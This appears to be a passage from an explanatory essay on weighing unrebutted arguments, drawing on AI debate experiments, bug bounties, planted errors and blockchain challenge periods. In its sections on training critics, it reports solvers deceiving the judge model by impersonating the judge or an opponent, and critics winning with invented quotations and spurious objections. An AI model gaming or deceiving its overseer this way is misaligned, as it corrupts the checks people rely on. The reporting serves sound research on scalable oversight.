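| Any one of three jurors | 0.94 | 0.78 | 77% | 46% |
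| At least two of three | 0.65 | 0.35 | 65% | 35% |
| All three | 0.22 | 0.06 | 54% | 23% |

When one juror is enough to accept a rebuttal, the lack of a successful rebuttal is stronger evidence that a report is sound than under any other rule in the table. But only 22% of sound reports would survive, and a successful rebuttal would be very weak evidence of a flaw. When all three jurors must agree, a successful rebuttal is strong evidence of a flaw, but the lack of one is almost no evidence that the report is sound. If the jurors always made the same mistakes, all four rows would be the same as the first.

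The council doesn't have to use the same rule for every decision. It could send the report back to the engineers for a reply whenever one juror finds an objection convincing, and reject the report only if all three find the objection convincing after hearing the reply.

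## AI critics that may agree and AI critics that must object

A council that hires an engineer to review the dam report can ask her for the strongest case against it or ask her whether it is sound. If she has to argue against it, she will object even if the report is sound, so the councillors learn nothing from the fact that she objected and have to judge how good her objection is. If she is free to agree, her agreement is evidence for the report as long as she agrees with sound reports more often than with flawed ones.

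Developers who use AI models as critics face the same choice, and recent experiments have tried both kinds of critic.

### What a critic's agreement is worth

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, one model proposes an answer, and a second copy of it, the critic, says whether it agrees. A weaker model from the same family then judges the answer. The critic is told that it loses if it disagrees with an answer the judge accepts. The tasks are 976 programming problems and 120 puzzles in which the model must infer a rule from examples of coloured grids and apply it to a new grid.

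The published counts show how often each critic agreed with right answers and with wrong answers. The likelihood ratio of agreement is the first rate divided by the second. The last two columns show how confident a judge who started at 50% should then be that the answer is right.

| Critic | Task | Agrees with right answers | Agrees with wrong answers | Ratio of agreement | Belief after agreement | Belief after objection |
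|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | puzzles | 99% | 22% | 4.4 | 82% | 2% |
| Opus 4.6 | puzzles | 97% | 51% | 1.9 | 66% | 5% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | code | 95% | 27% | 3.5 | 78% | 6% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | code | 84% | 37% | 2.2 | 69% | 21% |
| gpt-oss-120B | code | 96% | 53% | 1.8 | 64% | 9% |
| Any critic that must object | either | 0% | 0% | none | never happens | 50% |

All five critics rarely objected to right answers but failed to object to many wrong ones, so the judge should give an objection much more weight than agreement. The 2% and 5% figures are rough because the two critics tested on the puzzles made only three mistaken objections between them.

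Critics that endorsed a wrong answer had usually accepted the proposer's account of the problem and checked the answer against it. An engineer would make the same mistake by recalculating the dam report's figures without questioning its choice of equations.

### Five pairs of models

The comparison was a consultancy in which the proposer argues for its own answer, so it never has to defend an answer it thinks is wrong, as advisers in earlier experiments did. Elasky and colleagues scored the judges with macro-F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and gives equal weight to how well a judge identifies right answers and wrong ones. The gains below are in hundredths of a point.

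| Critic and judge | Gain from debate | Wrong answers accepted, as a share of all answers | Correct verdicts that the judge had checked for itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | 14.0 | 18.3% → 8.3% | 88% → 91% |
| Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 | 15.7 | 27.7% → 18.5% | 100% → 100% |
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | 14.0, or 7.3 with a simpler prompt | 16.0% → 8.7% | 99% → 98% |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | none | 13.3% → 14.9% | 67% → 53% |
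| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | none | 13.5% → 13.5% | 82% → 31% |

The arrows run from consultancy to debate. In the three pairings that gained from debate, the judges accepted far fewer wrong answers than under consultancy and rejected about as many right ones. When Elasky and colleagues instead gave the judge two independent consultants on the programming problems, one Qwen pairing did no better than with a single consultant, and the other did worse.

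They conclude that debate helps when the critic is better at telling right answers from wrong ones than a judge who sees only the answer, and the judge checks what the critic says instead of taking the critic's word for it.

The first condition explains why a critic's reliability alone doesn't predict the gain. Agreement from Opus 4.6 and from gpt-oss-120B had almost the same likelihood ratio, but only the Opus pairing gained. The Opus 4.5 judge scored only 0.62 when it saw just the answer, so it could learn a lot from its critic. The gpt-oss-20B judge already scored 0.79 on its own tasks, about as well as its critic. Similarly, when Elasky and colleagues replaced the judge in the larger Qwen pairing with a model as strong as the critic, the gain fell from 14.0 points to 3.3, because the new judge could find most of the flaws without help.

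Two of the programming problems illustrate the second condition. In one, a program had to build a tree of connected points whose branch sizes added up to a given total. The critic objected that the program accepted totals too small to be possible. The judge, Qwen3.5-35B, then tried three points with a total of 3, found that the program built a tree with a total of 5, and rejected the answer. In the other, the critic pointed out that the program failed when the input was zero. The judge, gpt-oss-20B, incorrectly replied that the program had a special rule for zero and accepted the wrong answer with 99% confidence.

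The evidence for the second condition is weaker than the table suggests. An AI model read the transcripts and decided whether each judge had checked the answer, and nobody compared its decisions with a person's. Both conditions also failed in the same two pairings, so the experiment can't show whether each matters separately.

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) later wrote in *When does debate help a weak judge?* that the judges were probably "just rubber stamping" much of the time. For the larger Qwen pairing on code, the judge's recall (roughly, the share of cases it classified correctly) was 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when the critic was wrong. Critics may go wrong mainly on hard questions, which would explain part of the difference. But if a judge mostly copies its critic, its verdict is little better evidence than the critic's opinion in the first table, and a councillor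 shouldn't count the two separately.

The later account also adds three pairings on mathematics problems. In the gpt-oss pairing, the judge scored 0.750 when it saw only the answer, 0.682 after consultancy, where it heard one side, and 0.746 after debate. Debate therefore avoided the harm done by consultancy but did not improve on showing the judge the answer alone.

Julian Michael, first author of the 2023 experiment with hidden stories, objected in a comment that a critic who may agree is closer to a grading aid than to an opponent. Debate was meant to work even when one side is trying to win with a false answer, and these critics had not been trained to do that. Michael also worried that macro-F1 would favour debate, because judges in a consultancy tend to agree with the consultant. Elasky and colleagues answered that plain accuracy also rose, by 8 to 11 points in the three pairings that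 gained, but accepted that their debates were not adversarial.

### Objections that nobody answers

Each full debate had two further rounds, in which the proposer and the critic spoke at the same time. When Elasky and colleagues removed these rounds, the judge saw only the answer and the critic's first statement. In the three pairings that gained, the judge gave the same verdict as in the full debate in 94% to 99% of cases, and the scores did not differ significantly, so nearly all of the gain came from the critic's first statement.

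This experiment is weak evidence that a council need not let the engineers answer an objection, a conclusion that would contradict the UK Supreme Court's reasons for making TUI question Pennington in person. The replies seldom had much to correct, because the three critics had objected to at most 5% of the right answers, whereas an advocate's closing speech might find fault with most sound reports. The judges could also see the whole problem and test an objection themselves, which a councillor usually can't do.

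The experiment also provides little evidence about what a missing reply means, because both sides had to speak in every round and neither could show by staying silent that it had no answer. In the short version, the proposer had no chance to reply, so a judge would have been wrong to treat every unanswered objection as one the proposer couldn't answer.

Some of the transcripts contain objections that a reply should have settled. In one puzzle the critic, Opus 4.6, worked out the correct rule but misread a 6 in the proposer's grid as a 7 and called the answer wrong. The proposer quoted the row again, and the critic repeated the mistake. Even a judge who could not solve the puzzle could have seen from the row that the critic was wrong.

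Replies made more difference in other experiments. The research group Arcadia Alignment had models write many solutions, critiques and replies, then selected the ones that did best with a weak judge. Letting the proposer reply made the selected solutions more accurate on programming problems and grid puzzles but less accurate on formal proofs. The main comparison used only 28 questions, so the difference between tasks may not generalize.

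### Training critics to win

Unlike Elasky and colleagues, Kenton and colleagues trained on the judge's verdicts in their experiment with mathematics problems, where one model was both solver and critic. For comparison, they trained the same model with the judge but no critic, and again with the true answers in place of the judge.

Without a critic, the solver soon learned to mislead the judge. It added comments to its solutions pretending to be the judge or an opponent. These comments appeared in about 90% of solutions when training was 30% complete and in nearly all of them by 60%. The judge's written assessments shrank from 3,000 words to 500, and its verdicts became less accurate. The solver's accuracy also fell, even though its reward kept rising.

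With a critic, the judge stayed accurate for much longer. The solver's accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% with the true answers, so the critic recovered about 45% of the difference. This two-point gain comes from four training runs with a critic and three without, and Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that their statistics overstate its certainty. They consider it more important that accuracy stayed near its peak. A developer without the true answers can't tell when accuracy starts to fall, so can't stop training at the best moment.

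Kenton and colleagues wrote two sets of instructions for the critic:

- The "Honest Broker" must point out an error that changes the final answer or, if there is none, confirm that the solution is correct.
- The "Incentive-Aligned" critic must give the strongest evidence against the solution. If it finds no error, it must not say so, and should tell the judge which part deserves the most attention.

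The instructions require only the second critic to object, but after training both critics behaved the same way. They pointed out real gaps in the reasoning but also complained about trivial ambiguities, such as whether a problem meant real or complex numbers. Early in training the critic often conceded that a solution was right, and by the end it rarely did. Conceding usually gave the solver the votes, so the reward effectively required the critic to object regardless of its instructions. Rewards also overrode the solver's instructions. When Kenton and colleagues told it to give wrong answers, it learned to solve the problems instead.

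Suppose that at the start of training a critic objects to 70% of wrong solutions and 10% of right ones, so an objection is 7 times as likely if the solution is wrong. If by the end it objects to 99% of wrong solutions and 98% of right ones, an objection is only about 1.01 times as likely if the solution is wrong. A judge who still treats an objection as a sign that the solution is wrong will be misled, even though the critic's instructions have not changed.

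Kenton and colleagues defend compulsory objection in a blog post about the experiment. They compare the critic to a defence lawyer, who argues as strongly as possible whether or not the client is guilty. Developers discard the critiques after training and keep only the solver, so a critic's lies are acceptable if they teach the solver to give correct answers. This is a good reason for a developer to want such a critic, but it doesn't help a council, which needs a verdict on one report and can't excuse its critic's lies as part of training.

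Fierce critics need length limits, even for training. In early runs without limits, critics exploited the judge so successfully that the solver's accuracy collapsed. Limits of 50 to 150 words prevented this, though critics still used bold type, capital letters and claims of "irrefutable" flaws. The limits may also have stopped critics from explaining subtle errors. If so, the lack of a convincing objection should reassure a judge less about a subtle step than about a simple calculation.

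The judge was easier to fool when Kenton and colleagues weakened it by stopping it from reasoning before it answered and limiting it to 50 words. Critics invented quotations and falsely said that the solver had misread the question. When the solver could reply, its replies were often as aggressive as the critiques, but they brought the judge's attention back to the mathematics. The solver became nearly as accurate as it had been with the stronger judge and no reply.

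### Why accuracy can rise while the judge gets worse

According to Kenton and colleagues, Wells and colleagues (2026) also trained a solver and a critic on mathematics problems with a weaker judge in concurrent work. The solver became more accurate, but the critic learned to exploit the judge with spurious objections, and this problem grew worse during training.

Kenton and colleagues point to differences in the set-up. They used harder problems and more capable models than Wells and colleagues, whose model could already solve most of its problems before training. Kenton and colleagues think this is why Wells and colleagues limited how long the model could reason. A critic that faces mostly correct solutions has few real errors to find, so it can win often only by making false objections seem convincing. Kenton and colleagues also think critics will probably learn to exploit the judge unless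 something restrains them, so the two experiments disagree less than their headline results suggest.

Some invented figures show how a solver can improve while the judge becomes less reliable. Here an objection succeeds if it persuades the judge to reject the solution, and the judge begins at even odds:

| Critic | Succeeds against wrong solutions | Succeeds against right solutions | Belief in the solution if the objection succeeds | Belief if it fails |
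|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 60% | 10% | 14% | 69% |
| Learns only to attack right solutions | 60% | 50% | 45% | 56% |
| Learns to attack all solutions better | 90% | 50% | 36% | 83% |

The first two columns of figures are the rebuttal probability h and the false rebuttal rate f. In the second row, training has raised only f, so an objection's success or failure has become weak evidence of whether the solution is right. But a right solution still survives half the time and a wrong one only 40% of the time, so the solver earns more by being right and may keep improving. In the third row, h has risen as well. A successful objection is weaker evidence than it was before training, but a failed one is stronger evidence, because wrong solutions now survive only 10% of the time. A judge who knows only that training has made the critic win more often can't tell which row applies unless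 someone measures the critic's success against right and wrong solutions separately.

A critic can become too aggressive even without a judge to persuade. *Critique-RL* (2025) rewarded critics according to how another model's answers changed after it read their comments. The critics' suggestions could become more aggressive, which encouraged the other model to correct wrong answers but also made it more likely to abandon right ones.

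Critics may not need training to be useful. In the experiment by Arcadia Alignment, adding an ordinary critic made the selected solutions more accurate overall, but choosing the critiques that most lowered the judge's opinion of a solution added almost nothing. But in early trials by Kenton and colleagues, training with a fixed critic worked no better than training with none. This may be because Arcadia Alignment chose among only a few dozen solutions, while a solver in training makes many more attempts and has time to learn what a fixed critic misses. Arcadia Alignment also noticed a problem with objecting too readily. Its critics had no room to reason in private, so they often announced several flaws that weren't there before finding a real one, and by then the judge had reason to distrust them.

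Kenton and colleagues also tried rewarding critics with the true answers. A critic learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones fairly well, but it improved only slowly when its reward depended on persuading the judge of the truth. They suspect the judge's verdicts changed too rarely or were too inconsistent for the critic to learn from. Allowing draws, which might have made it safer for a critic to concede, did not help.

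Elasky and colleagues propose a different reward. If the proposer and the critic disagree, one gains and the other loses. If they agree, neither gains, and both lose if the answer is wrong. This discourages the critic from approving everything, but a critic that agrees can at best break even. If the judge decides who wins, and gains and losses are the same size, a critic that can talk the judge out of right answers more than half the time still does better by objecting to them.

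## Rewards, planted errors and challenge periods

Rewards affect how human critics behave too. Software companies pay bounties to outsiders who find security holes, and the council could promise £5,000 to whoever finds a serious flaw in the dam report. If nobody claims the bounty, how much that should reassure the councillors depends on whether the offer led anyone to look for flaws.

### When checking pays

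Suppose a check costs an engineer £100 worth of time and computing, and gives her a 0.5 chance of finding a flaw if there is one. If p is the chance that the report is flawed, she earns p × 0.5 × £5,000 on average. Checking therefore pays only if

p > cost / (chance of finding a flaw × reward) = 100 / (0.5 × 5,000) = 4%

If engineers already think the chance of a flaw is below 4%, nobody will open the report to earn the bounty. The bounty will go unclaimed whether or not the report is sound, so the lack of a claim has a likelihood ratio of 1.

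A report that is more likely to be flawed attracts checks until it reaches the same limit. Suppose the chance of a flaw starts at 50%, and engineers check one after another, each announcing the result. If they miss flaws independently, every clean check halves the odds of a flaw. The chance falls to 33%, 20%, 11%, 5.9% and then 3.0%. A sixth check no longer pays, so the bounty can't raise confidence in the report above 97%. To pay for checking until the chance of a flaw is 1%, the council would have to offer £20,000, and for 0.1% it would have to offer £200,000.

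Competition makes each engineer less willing to start checking. If two engineers check at the same time and split the reward when both succeed, the threshold for starting rises from 4% to 5.3%.

When checking costs less, a reward can make it worthwhile to look for less likely errors. In 2007 the physicist Garrett Lisi offered $100 for sign errors in his online notes, and in September 2026 an AI agent claimed the prize, as FQxI's *I Paid the Clanker* recounts. Someone who spent $100 worth of time for a 0.5 chance of finding an error would lose money on average, even if she knew there was one. If an AI agent could make the same check for $1, checking would pay on average whenever the chance of an error exceeded 2%.

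In *Verifying the Verifiers*, Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott (2026) measured how well AI models detect errors in papers that evaluate economic policies. The lowest price at which a model would find half the errors fell about 90-fold in a year. A similar fall in the cost of checking the dam report would cut the threshold from 4% to about 0.04%. The first reasoning models found about 30% of errors, while in July 2026 one model found 99% in papers with a single error each. These figures cover only the types of error on the researchers' list.

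### Too many claims

AI also makes it cheap to submit false claims. Suppose a worthless report costs £1 to produce, and the council's staff wrongly pay out on 1% of such reports. Each one earns its sender £50 on average, so the staff can expect many of them. If they receive 200 reports a week and have time to read ten, chosen at random, a report of a real flaw has only a 5% chance of being read that week. A bounty can therefore lower h even if it makes more people look for flaws, because the staff are less likely to read the reports that identify real ones.

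The maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, ended their bug bounty in January 2026 because fake and AI-generated reports were overwhelming them, according to TechRadar's *Curl will stop bug bounties program due to avalanche of AI slop*. They still accept reports but no longer pay for them. Hale (2026) writes in *GitHub restructures bug bounty program following flood of AI-generated reports* that GitHub, a code-sharing platform, instead split its bounty into a public scheme and a private one.

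Even correct reports can be too numerous to check. The computer scientist Donald Knuth welcomed corrections to his books for more than fifty years, but he says in *Moratorium* that readers with AI models now send reports faster than he can check them, and that most recent ones repeat errors already reported. He will not look at any report that arrived after 25 November 2026 until he has posted an updated list of errors for the book it concerns. Until then, a lack of newly confirmed errors in that book is almost no evidence that none remain.

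The council could ask for a £60 deposit and return it if the claim succeeds. The sender of a worthless report would then expect to gain £50 and lose £59.40. An engineer who has found a real flaw and has a 0.8 chance of convincing the staff would expect to gain £4,000 and lose £12, so the deposit should hardly affect her decision. It could still deter someone who distrusts the council or can't spare the money.

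Someone must also decide which claims deserve payment. The psychologist Ruben Arslan offers rewards for errors in his own papers, such as €10 for a coding error that changes a number in a supplement. In *Bug Bounty Program*, he promises either to pay within two months or to argue why the reported error isn't one. An honest author can run such a scheme, but the council shouldn't let the engineering firm decide whether someone has found a flaw in the firm's own report.

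### Paying for the check itself

The 4% threshold no longer applies if the council pays an engineer for her time whatever she finds. Arslan, Malte Elson and Ian Hussey took roughly this approach in Estimating the Reliability and Robustness of Research (ERROR), a programme that pays reviewers to look for mistakes in influential psychology papers. The programme's budget is 250,000 Swiss francs for the four years to January 2028, according to the University of Bern's *ERROR*.

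Nature's *Cash for catching scientific errors* (2024) sets out the payments. A reviewer gets up to 1,000 francs for checking a paper, plus a bonus of up to 2,500 francs that grows with the seriousness of any errors. The paper's authors get 250 francs for answering questions and sharing their data, and another 250 if the reviewer finds only minor errors or none. The fee makes it worthwhile to check a paper that is probably sound, and the bonus gives the reviewer a reason to check it carefully.

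Elson argues that science can't keep relying on luck to find errors. He points to a 2010 paper by the economists Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff that influenced European budget policy. Three years later, a student, Thomas Herndon, tried to reproduce it for a class assignment and found errors, including a key calculation that left out five of the 20 countries. Reinhart and Rogoff admitted the errors but maintained that their overall conclusion was right.

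By July 2025 ERROR had published four full reviews of the 100 it planned, according to Elson's letter in *The ERROR project*. One of the four found a major error that affected a core conclusion of Hehman and colleagues (2018), which linked police use of lethal force to regional racial bias. ERROR recommended that the authors seek a correction. With only four reviews, the 95% confidence interval for the share of papers with such an error runs from about 1% to 81%.

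The four may also be unrepresentative, because ERROR reviews a paper only if its authors agree. By August 2024 the team had selected 134 papers and obtained consent to review 17. Some of the other authors no longer had their data or could not legally share it, but most never replied. Authors who suspect they made a serious mistake have good reason not to reply. The neuroscientist Jan Wessel, whose paper was the first to go through the process, knew Elson from college and discussed with him which paper to submit. ERROR also struggles to find reviewers, because many qualified people are doctoral students or postdoctoral researchers, who risk their careers by criticising senior colleagues.

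Wessel's paper shows how much a paid check can miss. The reviewer, Russell Poldrack, checked 10% of the earlier studies that the paper surveyed and found only minor errors, such as values that Wessel had copied incorrectly. The Transmitter's *Bounty hunting for blunders* says that Wessel then had his trainees re-check every study, and that they found more mistakes and made some new ones. According to Nature, Wessel's simulation put the chance of at least one remaining error in the data at 96%. None of the errors changed the paper's results, so a reader could still reasonably rely on its conclusion.

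### Planting errors

Paying reviewers doesn't show how thoroughly they checked the report. The council can measure that by having someone put known errors into a copy before the reviewers see it, a method software engineers call error seeding. Researchers have used planted errors to study peer reviewers in general, but the council would use them to assess this particular review.

Suppose the council plants 20 errors, and the reviewers find 15 of them along with six real ones. If they found the same share of real errors as planted ones, 75%, there were 6/0.75 = 8 real errors, and two remain. This estimate is rough because the numbers are small. If every number of real errors was equally likely beforehand, there is about a 13% chance that none remain and a 22% chance that at least five do.

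The same method applies when nobody finds a real error, which is the council's usual position. If the reviewers find 15 of 20 planted errors and no real ones, they would have had about a 25% chance of missing a real flaw. If they never fault a sound report, their silence has a likelihood ratio of 4, and a councillor who began at even odds should be 80% confident that the report is sound. The 95% confidence interval for their detection rate runs from 51% to 91%, so the ratio could be as low as 2 or as high as 11, but this rough estimate is still much better than guessing h.

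All these figures assume that real errors are as hard to find as planted ones. If the reviewers were half as likely to find a real error as a planted one, the six they found would imply 16 in total, leaving ten unfound. Planted errors are often too easy to find, because the planter just changes a number or deletes a sentence, while an author's own mistakes are the ones left after the author has tried to remove them.

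The assumption fails for a deliberately hidden flaw, because someone who writes an obfuscated argument chooses a flaw that reviewers are unlikely to find. Suppose reviewers have a 5% chance of finding it. Their silence would then have a likelihood ratio of about 1.05, even if they found 19 of 20 ordinary planted errors, which would imply a ratio of 20. The council could also pay an expert to plant hidden flaws, but it would learn only how well reviewers find flaws hidden by that expert.

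Planting can also change how people review. Reviewers who know there are 20 planted errors may stop once they have found 20. Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott found that AI models detect a smaller share of errors when a paper contains several, so a copy with 20 planted errors may get a worse review than a clean one would. Spreading the planted errors over many copies is safer. The planter must also keep an accurate list, hidden from the reviewers, so that the council can remove every planted error afterwards.

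Two reviewers who work separately can give a similar estimate without planted errors. Suppose the first finds 12 errors, the second finds 10, and 8 are on both lists. The second reviewer has found two thirds of the errors on the first reviewer's list, so her 10 are probably about two thirds of all the errors. That suggests a total of 15. Together they have found 14, which leaves one. If the same errors are easy for both reviewers to find, their lists will overlap more, and the estimate will be too low.

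### Accepting a result unless someone disputes it

A judge can also set a deadline and accept whatever nobody has disputed by then. The best-developed version comes from blockchains, which are ledgers copied across many computers. Normally every computer repeats every calculation, which is reliable but takes a lot of computing power.

In a design called an optimistic rollup, an operator does the calculations off the blockchain and posts the results with a deposit. The results become final after a challenge period, often about a week, unless somebody disputes them. A challenger repeats the calculation, posts a deposit and says the result is wrong. In many designs, the two sides then narrow the dispute by repeatedly halving the calculation, as Alice and Bob did when they counted primes, until they disagree about a single step. The blockchain carries out that step itself, and the loser forfeits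 their deposit.

The design needs only one honest and able checker, who can prove that a result is false even if a thousand others are lazy or have taken bribes. But that checker needs the underlying data, enough money for the deposit and a way to get the challenge onto the blockchain in time. If every checker runs software with the same bug, they may all accept the same wrong result.

The council could adopt a challenge period for the dam report, but a dispute about clay can't be narrowed to a step that a machine can settle. An engineer also needs longer than a week. Suppose the time critics need to find and report a flaw follows an exponential distribution with an average of 30 days. They would have a 21% chance of meeting a seven-day deadline and a 95% chance of meeting a 90-day one. Silence would then be about 1.3 times as likely for a sound report as for a flawed one after seven days,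 and 20 times as likely after 90. The longer period would leave the town's reservoir empty for three months.

### The verifier's dilemma

If checkers always catch false results, operators have no reason to post any. The checkers then earn nothing and may stop checking, which makes cheating profitable again. In 2015, Loi Luu, Jason Teutsch and colleagues introduced the term "verifier's dilemma" for a related problem, in which people who run a blockchain's computers lose time checking other people's calculations and so have a reason to skip the checks.

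Suppose an operator would gain £90,000 from a false result if nobody challenged it, but would lose a £10,000 deposit if someone did, with half going to the challenger. Only one person can check the result, and a £100 check always exposes a false one. In equilibrium, the checker must be indifferent about checking, so 2% of results are false (£100/£5,000). The operator must be indifferent about cheating, so the checker checks 90% of the time. Silence is therefore 10 times as likely when a result is true as when it is false, and about 0.2% of unchallenged results are false.

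If the deposit rises to £90,000 and the reward to £45,000, only 0.22% of results are false. The checker looks only half the time, because a smaller risk of detection is now enough to deter the operator. About 0.11% of unchallenged results are false, which is lower than before. But the ratio of silence has fallen from 10 to 2, so most of the judge's confidence should now come from the operator's fear of losing the deposit.

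Truebit, a system for outsourcing calculations that Teutsch and Christian Reitwießner described in 2017, randomly requires whoever does a calculation to post a wrong answer. These forced errors carry no penalty, and checkers who notice them win a jackpot. If one result in 50 is a forced error, a jackpot of more than £5,000 makes a £100 check worthwhile even if nobody ever cheats. Users still pay for the checking, since the jackpots cost at least £100 per result on average.

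Truebit also has to stop a checker from posing as several people. If finders split the jackpot equally, a checker who shared it with one rival could raise her share from a half to two thirds by using two names. Truebit therefore pays a single finder the whole jackpot, two finders half each and three finders a quarter each. Using two names would then get her two quarters, the same half she would get with one.

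Economists have studied the similar question of who checks the checker, which Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott trace to David Rahman (2012). In Rahman's solution, an employer occasionally asks a worker in secret to slack off, and rewards the supervisor for reporting it.

A judge can also use forced errors to estimate h. If checkers caught 48 of the last 50 forced errors, they probably examine about 96% of results, and the ratio for their silence about a new result is about 25. This works well for calculations, because someone who repeats a calculation will notice a real error as easily as a forced one. In the dam report, a forced error in the arithmetic would show whether engineers had repeated the arithmetic, but not whether they had questioned the survey.

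### Keeping a record of the search

Critics usually publish only when they find something, so when none publishes, the council can't tell whether they searched carefully and found nothing or never searched. It could ask each critic to state in advance what she will check and then sign a report of the result, even if she finds no flaw.

Suppose the dam report has at most one flaw, which is equally likely to be in any of its 100 steps, and an engineer finds 90% of the flaws in the steps she checks. If she signs a clean report on steps 41 to 60, h is 0.18 and the ratio is 1.2. If five engineers each check a different 20 steps, h is 0.9 and the ratio is 10. If all five check steps 41 to 60, the ratio can't exceed 1.25, however careful they are. With the critics' plans in hand, the council can spot the gaps before it spends its money. It can also see when a critic promised to check something and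 then filed no report, which may mean that she found a problem and decided not to mention it.

The council can learn from the critic's record how much weight to give her signature. If she has found 16 flaws in earlier reports, and four more were later found in parts she had signed off, she has caught 80% of the known flaws, which suggests a ratio of 5 for her next clean report. Undiscovered flaws make her record look better than it is, and planting a few errors would help to correct it.

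A penalty makes the signature more informative. Suppose the engineer is paid £1,000 for her time whether or not she signs, earns another £1,000 if she signs a clean report, and must pay £20,000 if a flaw later emerges. Signing is worthwhile only if she thinks the chance of having to pay is below 5%. If half of all missed flaws come to light, her signature shows only that she thinks the chance of a flaw is below 10%. Too large a penalty would make her refuse to sign even sound reports.

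The firm should also keep a log of the arguments it discards, so that the council can see how many drafts it tested. If it tested 20 drafts on private critics and published the one that survived, the silence of similar critics in public means very little. There is a partial precedent in medicine, where the editors of several leading journals announced in 2004 that they would require researchers to register clinical trials before enrolling patients, so that unwelcome results would be harder to hide. But a trial is hard to hide because it involves hospitals and patients, while a firm can test a draft on an AI model in minutes and leave it out of the log. Timestamps wouldn't reveal the omission, because they only prove that the logged drafts existed on certain dates.

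### Choosing a procedure

The procedures strengthen different links in the chain that brings a rebuttal to the judge:

| Procedure | Link it strengthens | Main cost | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bounty | Critics look and speak | The reward, and staff to read claims | Nobody checks work that seems safe, and false claims bury real ones |
| Fee for checking | Critics look | A payment for every check | Authors may refuse access, and reviewers may skim |
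| Planted errors | The judge learns how many flaws critics find | Making, tracking and removing the errors | Real flaws may be harder to find, especially hidden ones |
| Challenge period | Critics speak in time and get a hearing | Delay and deposits | No able checker looks before the deadline |
| Forced errors | Critics keep looking when real errors are rare | Jackpots | Checkers may look only for the kind of error that pays |
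| Critics' signed records | The judge learns who looked, and where | Fees and record-keeping | Missed flaws may never come to light |
| Advocate's log | The judge learns how the advocate chose the argument | Record-keeping and audits | The advocate leaves drafts out |

The council should start by raising the lowest chance in the first calculation for the dam report, the 0.5 chance that an examiner would find the flaw. Suppose it instead pays a named engineer to examine the report and sign the result. This raises the chance of an examination from 0.8 to 1 and the chance that she reports a flaw she has found from 0.7 to 0.95. Then h rises from 0.25 to 0.43, but belief after silence rises only from 57% to 64%, because she still misses half of all flaws. If the council hires three such engineers who miss flaws independently, the chance that at least one finds the flaw is 0.875. With the other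 chances unchanged, h rises to 0.75 and belief to 80%.
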